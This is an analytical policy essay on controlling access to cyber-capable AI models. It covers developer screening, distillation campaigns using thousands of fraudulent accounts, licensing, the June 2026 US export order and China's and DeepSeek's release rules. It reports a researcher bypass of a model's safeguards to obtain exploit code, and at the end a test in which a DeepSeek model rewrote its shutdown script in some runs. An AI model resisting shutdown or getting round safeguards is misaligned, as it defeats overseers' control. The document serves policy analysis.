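Each tightening of the check turns away more legitimate users for every additional attacker it stops. Moving from the looser check to the starting example stops three more attackers and turns away 1,598 more legitimate users, or about 530 for each attacker. Moving from there to the stricter check turns away almost 5,000 for each additional attacker. That could be reasonable if one attacker could start an epidemic, but not if the attacker would otherwise get the same help from an open model.

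Letting refused applicants reapply admits more legitimate users but also more attackers. If everyone refused in the starting example applied again and the second decision were independent of the first, the number of legitimate users turned away would fall from 1,998 to 200, while the number of attackers admitted would rise from one to about two. After ten attempts each, about eight of the 20 attackers would have been admitted. Real decisions are not independent, because a researcher who lacks a certificate will fail again for the same reason and a forger may learn from each refusal.

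All these rates are invented, and a developer would struggle to measure its own. It can count complaints from legitimate users it refused, but it may never learn that it admitted an attacker.

### How access leaks

An attacker can avoid the check by buying or stealing an approved account, or by getting a job at an approved company. In the starting example, if thieves took over 0.1% of the 17,982 legitimate accounts, attackers would gain about 18 accounts, compared with the one that got past the check. Secure log-ins may therefore matter more than stricter screening. OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory for individual Daybreak accounts from September. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept API keys (the codes that programs use to log in) for Defense Access.

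False accounts can also exist in very large numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 of them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average of about 670 exchanges per account need not look unusual for a busy customer. Resellers ran the accounts in networks, one with more than 20,000 at once, and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

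Anthropic listed security research programmes, education accounts and start-up accounts among the routes that people most often exploited to set up false accounts, and it tightened verification for all of them. Requiring photo identification and business records should make it much harder to collect thousands of accounts, but it is less of an obstacle to an extortionist, who needs only one.

A thief could also take the weights themselves, which would give him the same freedom as someone who had downloaded an open model.

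### How distillation produces a cheaper substitute

The accused developers wanted Claude's answers for distillation, to pass some of its abilities on to their own models. Answers that include the reasoning behind them are the most useful, because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result. The stronger model can also be used to grade answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude do this so that it could reward its own model for good ones.

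Distillation can cost far less than discovering the same methods independently. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 3,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, all the answers would cost $1.2 million, less than 1% of the cost of training a leading model. The distiller still needs a capable model to start from and enough computing power to train it. But if the distiller publishes the weights, any host can sell access to the copied ability at close to the cost of computing, without the original developer's safeguards and without requiring users to apply.

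Copying a safeguarded version should transfer less of a dangerous capability, since the filters withhold the most useful examples. But the filters still allow ordinary programming, tool use and reasoning, which attackers also need and which were the main targets of the February campaigns. Anthropic has since claimed that Zhipu (Z.ai) extracted cyber skills from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

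It is hard to judge how much the copying contributed. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and those companies have skilled engineers of their own. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges, which seems too few to explain a whole model. But Just Security reports that OpenAI has told a congressional committee that DeepSeek also harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

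In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presented early evidence that new defences had cut distillers' data collection by 90% to 99%. The company restricts how customers can move Claude's reasoning between accounts, blocks attempts to extract it, and bans or charges persistent offenders. Anthropic puts its false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

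At the same rate of requests, a campaign that used to take one month would take ten after a 90% reduction and more than eight years after a 99% reduction. This would be a substantial delay, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Distillers can also keep the data they already have and turn to a rival developer with weaker defences.

### Developers as gatekeepers

Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as kingmakers because access to their models has become a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data. The advantage may be large. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Elisity, which sells network security, advertises its place in Anthropic's programme. Futurum Group's *Ridge Security’s Entry into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* argues that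 membership is starting to influence which suppliers customers choose.

The developers also have a conflict of interest because they sell security products themselves. Anthropic decides whether other security companies may build on the model behind its own product, Claude Security, and on what terms. This is a conflict even if Anthropic has never refused a competitor unfairly. Its ban on products that let clients prompt the model is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it also stops those companies from offering their clients anything close to direct access.

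OpenAI has responded by admitting as many legitimate defenders as it can verify. When the company announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Anthropic has moved in the same direction by replacing much of its hand-picking with published requirements. Both companies also let approved partners build the restricted models into their own products. Someone still has to choose who gets access as long as a model is too dangerous to give to everyone.

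Published requirements are a good answer to the charge of favouritism when they are specific. OpenAI's factors for Daybreak include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which leaves the company a lot of discretion. Its safety framework doesn't limit that discretion. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it.

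Admitting more users does less to address the complaint that private companies decide who gets access without outside supervision. The companies write the criteria, judge the applications and can withdraw access later. If one developer refuses a firm, the firm can apply to the other or use an open model such as GLM-5.3. This competition limits both developers' power only while the alternatives are good enough for the firm's work.

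## Permission required by governments

A government can take some of these decisions away from developers by making it an offence to do certain things with a model without a licence. It then has to choose which acts need one. Different people may train, release, export, host and use the same model, and requiring a licence for one of these acts does not restrict the others.

| Act that needs a licence | Who has to apply | What the government can know by then | What the rule misses |
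|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Planned computing and data, but not what the model will be able to do | Smaller training runs and runs abroad |
| Release | The developer | Results of tests on the finished model | Foreign releases, stolen weights and abilities the tests failed to find |
| Export | Whoever supplies the model to foreigners | Test results and the destination | Misuse at home and weights that are already public |
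| Hosting | Companies that run models for customers | How customers use the model | Private machines and hosts abroad |
| Use | Each user | The user's identity and stated purpose | Anyone with a private copy |

A government that waits until a later stage to require permission can learn more about the model first, but it has more people to supervise, because a few companies train the leading models and hundreds of millions of people use them. For a model with open weights, release is the last point at which a government can block every copy by refusing permission once.

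### The case for licensing large developers

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues make the best-known case for government regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argue that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model after deployment, and that the abilities then spread quickly. They want public bodies to set safety standards and developers to register and report their work, so that regulators know what they are building. Regulators would also need enforcement powers, which might include requiring a licence to train or deploy the most capable models.

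Fines and lawsuits after the event are enough for most industries. They work badly if the harm is too large for any company to pay for, or if the company has published weights that it can't recall. A licensing requirement lets the regulator refuse permission beforehand.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar proposal to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He wanted a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to take licences away from companies that broke safety standards. He also said that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies and open-source developers.

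Critics reply that licensing protects the companies that ask for it. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, themselves warn that it could reduce competition and that companies could gain too much influence over their regulator. A high threshold would exempt a start-up with a small model, but any useful threshold would cover the rivals that do most to push prices down, such as Moonshot AI, because they are no longer small.

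Closed sellers would gain from that. The Cato Institute notes that leaders of closed laboratories have criticised their more open competitors as inherently risky. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* disputes the claim by Dean Ball of OpenAI that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. A commercial interest is a good reason not to let the companies that benefit set the threshold and the tests, though it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

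Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in June 2026 called for a government power to block or deter the deployment of a model that outside assessment had found to present unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### What a licence does to prices

If a licence cost a company $10 million a year in tests, audits, lawyers and staff, that would be 20% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $50 million and 0.2% for one that takes in $5 billion.

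| | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Tokens sold at $2 per million | 25 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| Licence cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.2% |
| Licence cost per million tokens | $0.40 | $0.004 |

The smaller firm can't add 40 cents to its price without losing customers to the larger one, so it has to accept a lower profit or leave the market. A government could charge fees in proportion to revenue, but a thorough test of a model costs about the same whoever sells it. A developer that gives its weights away under an MIT licence is even worse off, because it can't pass any of the $10 million on to the companies that host the model.

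Waiting for permission also costs money. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of achieving a given test score falls by about two thirds in the quarter after a model first reaches it. A developer that could have charged $9 per million tokens when it finished its model may find rivals charging about $3 when it receives permission three months later. If every developer has to wait, buyers go three months without the new model and the price cuts it would have caused.

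If some firms leave the market, the others can charge more. In a standard model of competition named after the economist Cournot, n identical sellers each decide how much capacity to offer, and the price settles at

price = marginal cost × (n × e) / (n × e − 1)

where e is the price elasticity of the whole market without its minus sign. With a marginal cost of $1 and an elasticity of 1.5, ten sellers charge $1.07, four charge $1.20, two charge $1.50 and a monopolist charges $3. Real sellers differ in cost and quality, so these prices only illustrate the direction and rough size of the effect.

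The extortionist from the earlier example needs 20 million tokens. If the number of sellers fell from ten to two, he would pay less than $9 more, while a company that uses a trillion tokens a year would pay about $430,000 more. Higher prices therefore burden lawful heavy users but barely affect a criminal planning a single attack. Licensing makes his attack harder only through its conditions, such as required safeguards, or by keeping a capable model off the market.

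### The order of 12 June 2026

The United States had no licensing law for AI models in June 2026. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary cooperation on testing and disclaimed any mandatory licence, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two models already on sale.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
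|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for any foreign person's access, and Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models |
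| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently prompted the government to act.

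The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The licence requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for Americans too. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic's other models stayed available.

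The two sides disagreed about how serious the discovery was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 did both. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

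Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and wanted its product back on sale, but the results are specific, and the government hasn't published comparable evidence for its side. If the results are right, the order didn't stop anyone from getting the capability in Amazon's report, because an attacker could have got it from a Chinese model that the order didn't cover. The stronger reason for worry was what a broader bypass might have exposed, since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic said testers had not found such a bypass.

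### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never used one to control so many people's access to a product. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the new step was applying export law to the mere use of a model.

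Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision fits the order easily. The second concerns a list of countries, but the order also covered people from countries outside that list, such as Canada, and treated civilians and intelligence officers alike.

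Even if the law covers the models, the Commerce Department has to show that a user's access counts as an export. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer who gives a foreign colleague the weights has probably released them, but a release is harder to show when a customer only types questions and reads the answers, because the customer never sees the weights.

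The department's past statements support the narrower reading. Mayer Brown cites the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which found that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to technology does not count as a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to remote use, which suggests its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

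Commerce could answer that distillation makes access almost as good as a copy. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February also took millions of exchanges, so they offer little reason to treat a single user's question as the transfer of a model.

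Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop a cyber weapon. This theory would fit the danger better, but Commerce's letter named the two models and did not specify any answers. A rule based on answers would also leave most uses of the models unrestricted.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, argued in its lawsuit that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. The department withdrew the requirement a week later. The department's legal theory may be weak, but Anthropic had complied within hours because defying an export order can bring criminal penalties. A government can therefore achieve the effect of a licensing system, at least for a few weeks, without knowing whether the courts would uphold it.

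### How the order ended and what users did

The requirement lasted 18 days. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he withdrew the requirement altogether. The foreign organisations in Anthropic's partner programme waited longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government.

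Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance days after the model returned.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for its releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to impose the requirement again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. A statutory licence would normally include all of these.

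There is little evidence of what users did during the 18 days. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, a post on an anonymous developer blog, warned that software connected to Fable was already returning errors. It advised readers to switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6 and keep a second supplier ready. Most customers had used Fable for only three days, which must have made switching back easier. Customers who had spent a year building a product on it would have had much more to change.

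Foreign governments noticed how suddenly access could end. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron warned at the G7 summit that month that an American power to cut off access would damage the US companies as well as the economies building on their models. Users who have already downloaded a model can't lose it this way.

The order also influenced other releases. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to limit access this way. It had shared the partners' names with the government. Spencer Fane sees such staged access becoming normal, although the executive order describes the arrangement as voluntary.

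Nationality was a poor test of who might misuse the models. In principle, an American extortionist could have kept using Fable while Anthropic's foreign safety researchers could not. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had generally exempted foreigners in the United States from its controls on emerging technology because of the effect on American business.

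### Why published weights largely escape

American export law places few restrictions on published weights. Section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts software that is already widely disseminated. This exemption reflects a constitutional concern about free access to information.

The one American rule written for weights also treated open and closed models differently. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to any country, but it did not control open weights, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but National Law Review points out that the administration only stopped enforcing it. The rule was still in the regulations in mid-2026, and Commerce was planning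 a replacement that would formally remove it.

Exempting published weights from licensing creates an odd incentive, because a developer that keeps its weights private and monitors every customer may need a licence, while one that publishes the same weights may not. A government that applied the exemption mechanically would regulate monitored access, which it can still correct after release, but not the publication of weights, which it can't.

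Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still reduce the risk of open models if they apply at the right chokepoints. Governments can still regulate several of these points.

A permission requirement is most effective when it applies to the weights before publication. The US Commerce Department could in principle send a developer an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that specified exports need a license, while the weights are still private and the exemption for published software does not yet apply. A court might see this as a restriction on speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. The US government also can't require foreign developers,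 such as China's Moonshot AI, to ask permission before they publish.

Governments can also require permission to export chips. Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has reviewed exports of H200-class chips to China case by case, and cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them. Such promises are hard to verify, but a company that wants more chips has a reason to keep its promise. Restricting chips also makes the largest open models harder to train and serve, though it doesn't stop people from running small models on gaming graphics cards.

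Governments can also regulate hosts and the websites that distribute weights, though this does not affect private copies. Just Security has published a broader objection to export controls on open models, which is that they would end open access by requiring developers to check who downloads the weights, and would do little about domestic misuse.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act does not require a licence to train or release a general-purpose model. Developers must write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. Even then, they must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

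The exemption ends when a model presents what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes above 10^25 training operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. For a standard model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

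6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

A new model of this size would therefore be above the EU's threshold but below the 10^26 threshold in the American rule of 2025. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but Özcan and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are not equipped for models that nobody can recall once they are released.

American policy has favoured American open-weight models. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, contrasted earlier talk of a ban with the administration's wish to export the best open models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The administration has been less welcoming to Chinese open models. Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* reports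 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation.

Sanctions could stop American hosts from doing business with Moonshot. It is less clear whether they could also stop Americans from using weights that Moonshot has already published, because the main sanctions law protects "informational materials". A ban on American hosting would mainly burden law-abiding customers, since criminals could use a foreign host.

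Technology companies campaigned against restrictions on Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. This seems right for testing before release, but is harder to apply to duties such as monitoring, which a developer can't carry out on other people's machines.

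The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade instead of a prohibition. Leading American laboratories want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. This permission would increase the number of open models, but the proposal depends on tests that can find a dangerous ability before release.

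### China's draft export rules

China may soon require permission at a stage where American law does not. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. Exporters would need a licence for 26 of the 40 and could not export the other 14, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

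China's draft export controls cover the weights and source code of leading models. Their thresholds include 2 trillion weights and a place in the world's top ten on certain rankings. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also lists a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Accounts differ on how these thresholds combine with a further condition, that the model was trained on data China classes as important. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 both exceed the size threshold. A developer could stay under it by building a smaller model, but a good enough one would still meet the ranking threshold.

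China's draft export rules would not cover technology that is already public, and exports of open-source AI could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The draft is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which restricted hosted use under laws that exempt published software.

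One part of China's proposed export controls already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance and also register those already under way, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). ChinaTalk interprets this as a way for officials to collect information before deciding what to license.

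The ministry justified the controls partly by warning that non-state groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. Chinese officials also have reasons to keep models open. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that open releases have won China goodwill and foreign users, and that developers short of chips would struggle to serve all those users themselves. Webster, writing before the draft appeared, thought Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control.

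An automatic licence places little burden on developers as long as officials approve every application, but it gives officials a procedure for refusing applications later. Because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, a refusal by the Chinese government could delay the release of open weights with the next dangerous capability by more than any US licensing requirement could. The delay would last until a developer outside China published a comparable model.

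## Whom restriction delays

When China refuses to license a model's release, or an American developer screens its users, the restriction delays only people who can't get a similar capability elsewhere. A state intelligence agency might steal the weights, and an extortionist might use an open model from another country, while a hospital that follows the rules might have to wait. Whether a restriction makes the world safer depends on whom it delays, for how long, and what they would have done with the model.

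### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that an open model has to be judged by its marginal risk, which is the extra harm its release makes possible beyond what its substitutes already allow. An extortionist who already uses GLM-5.3 gains little from a new open model that writes attack code no better. But the first open model that can guide a novice through growing a virus could have a large marginal risk, even if it is mediocre at everything else.

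Marginal risk also differs from person to person because some have better substitutes than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model with three groups. When a developer restricts a model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through a middleman or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers act only if a capable model is easy to get. Defenders include companies, hospitals and volunteer maintainers, many of whom can't use the sophisticated attackers' routes.

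Suppose each group finds substitutes at a steady rate. Commey's starting value for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, which means that 7.6% of those still without a substitute find one each month. After a year, 0.924 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 39%, still have none. In general:

share still without a substitute = e^(−rate × time)

where e is about 2.718. If the developer had published the weights at the start, everyone would have the capability by then. People who would have found a substitute anyway gain nothing, so the release adds

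added capability = usefulness × e^(−rate × time)

where usefulness is how much the capability helps that group. With usefulness set at 1 for everyone, Commey's rates give these results:

| | Rate per year | Average wait | Added after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 13 months | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 17 months | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
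| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | Very long | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On these numbers, a release helps opportunistic attackers most, then defenders, then sophisticated attackers. Defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers because those attackers find substitutes faster. If the rates were 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, a release would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders after a year. Sophisticated attackers can also gain more than defenders, even when they find substitutes faster, if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence.

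The rate of zero for opportunistic attackers is hard to accept while other developers keep publishing strong models. If a rival publishes a comparable model five months later, opportunists can download that one, so the first release would have given them access five months sooner. Commey acknowledges leaving out events like this, which supply every group at once.

### Whether defenders act in time

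A developer can give selected defenders a model before releasing it widely, as Anthropic did at the start of Project Glasswing. This head start protects people only if the defenders finish their repairs before the wide release and before attackers find a substitute for the model.

Let m be the rate at which defenders put protection in place, s the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and t the length of the window in years. The two groups are in a race. Defenders finish first in a fraction m/(m + s) of cases, because in any short period their chance of finishing is proportional to m and the attackers' chance is proportional to s. The chance that at least one of them has finished by time t is 1 − e^(−(m + s)t). Multiplying the two gives

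chance that defenders act in time = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average time | Window | Chance that defenders act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (m = 2.5) | 13 months (s = 0.95) | 3 months | 0.42 |
| 5 months | 13 months | 6 months | 0.60 |
| 5 months | 13 months | 12 months | 0.70 |
| 5 months | 13 months | No limit | 0.72 |
| 2 years (m = 0.5) | 3 months (s = 4) | 12 months | 0.11 |
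| 2 years | 3 months | No limit | 0.11 |

The first three months of a window help more than the next nine. When defenders are slow and attackers fast, a longer window barely helps, but faster repairs still do. If the slow defenders in the last two rows cut their average repair time from two years to five months, their chance in a one-year window would rise from 0.11 to 0.38. Funding the verification and installation of repairs may therefore protect more people than delaying release.

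Very short windows help defenders little at any realistic repair speed. Moonshot AI opened hosted access to Kimi K3 eleven days before it published the weights. If it had reserved those days for defenders, their chance of acting in time under the formula would have been 7%, even with the faster repairs.

The formula assumes that attackers may find a substitute on any day, but a rival's open release reaches all of them on the same day. GLM-5.3 could build complete attack tools about five months after Mythos Preview could. At a rate of 2.5 a year, 65% of defenders would finish repairs within a fixed five months. If the attackers' wait were random and averaged five months, only 51% would finish first, however long the window. Repairs also need a minimum time for testing, which a steady rate doesn't account for, so short windows are probably worth less than the table suggests.

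Each result applies to a typical defender inside the programme. If those defenders look after half of a country's hospitals and have a 60% chance of acting in time, the programme protects about 30% of the country's hospitals. Hospitals outside the programme may even be worse off for a while if a published repair reveals the flaw, as in the Firefox experiment.

### Four release policies compared

Commey scores four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, with later years counting for less. The scores have no natural unit, and the policy with the highest score is best.

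| Policy | Who gets the model | Score at the starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Only users the developer admits | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, then everyone | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with removable safeguards | −1.112 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with few safeguards | −1.955 |

The best window lasted 1.72 years. Commey doesn't recommend that length, because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit and the window did only slightly better than safeguarded open weights.

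Safeguarded weights do much better than minimally restricted ones, even though sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards. Commey assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%. The 62% figure may be too high, because one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered copy with people who couldn't remove them on their own.

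Commey then repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the speed of each group and the harm from opportunistic misuse. Safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the range for each input. Narrower and wider ranges gave quite different shares:

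| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Main ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 7.7% | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window or safeguarded open weights | 91.8% | 74.9% | 57.1% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.5% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the wide ranges, safeguarded open weights came first 33.4% of the time, and controlled access came first almost as often. Someone who wanted to defend either policy could choose ranges that favoured it.

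The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse (the lowest quarter of the range) and in 38.2% of those with the most. It was best in 31.5% of the combinations where the general benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, were smallest and in 6.5% of those where they were largest. The attackers' speed made less difference than either. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the combinations where attackers found substitutes slowly and in 12.9% of those where they found them quickly.

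Some of Commey's assumptions consistently favour control, and others consistently favour openness. At the starting values, controlled access holds opportunistic misuse at 4% of its level under minimally restricted release for as long as the calculation runs. This overstates the effect of control if a rival's open model will reach the same attackers within months. In the other direction, Commey always ranks the more open policies higher on general benefits.

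### What developers and governments could measure

Commey states that all of these inputs are assumptions. The measured lag between open and closed models can't replace them, because it only shows when a substitute appears, and an attacker may need more time to get it working. The paper lists six quantities that nobody has measured, and the table pairs each with records that could help estimate it.

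| Unknown quantity | Records that could help |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute | Investigations that identify which model an attacker used and when it came out |
| How long defenders take, and what it costs them | Dates of application, approval and first use in access programmes |
| How long defenders take to turn access into protection | Dates on which they found, repaired and updated each flaw |
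| How much harm comes from people who act only after a public release | Attack reports before and after major open releases |
| How much extra protection wider access produces | Confirmed repairs by people outside the selected group |
| How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work | Refusal logs and the time needed to get an exception |

Developers already hold much of the information on applications and refusals. Repair times could come from Gold Eagle, a clearing house that the White House announced in July 2026. It is meant to check AI-assisted reports of software flaws and pass them to the organisations that need them. In its announcement, the White House said that Gold Eagle had started taking reports but gave no repair times.

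The harm from opportunistic attackers will be the hardest to estimate, although it had one of the largest effects in the simulation. Attacks may rise after a release for many reasons unrelated to it, and criminals rarely disclose which model they used. Comparing attacks that need the new capability with attacks that don't would help but would still leave a lot of uncertainty.

### DeepSeek's three levels

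In December 2026 DeepSeek adopted a release rule based on a comparison with substitutes. In its policy summary, dated 3 December, the company says it will keep publishing weights but sets conditions for its most capable models. The policy has three levels, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
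|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | A documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and approval by the committee |

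DeepSeek assigns a model separate levels for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine its level, so the rule can also apply to a specialised biological model.

DeepSeek needs separate approvals to offer a model on its website and to publish the model's files for download, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains. For every model it considers releasing for download, the company must also run tests without the filters that protect its hosted service, as 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

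The filters can make a large difference. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. The model did this in 40% of runs without the filters and 12% with them. A test of the hosted service alone would have understated how often the downloaded model does this.

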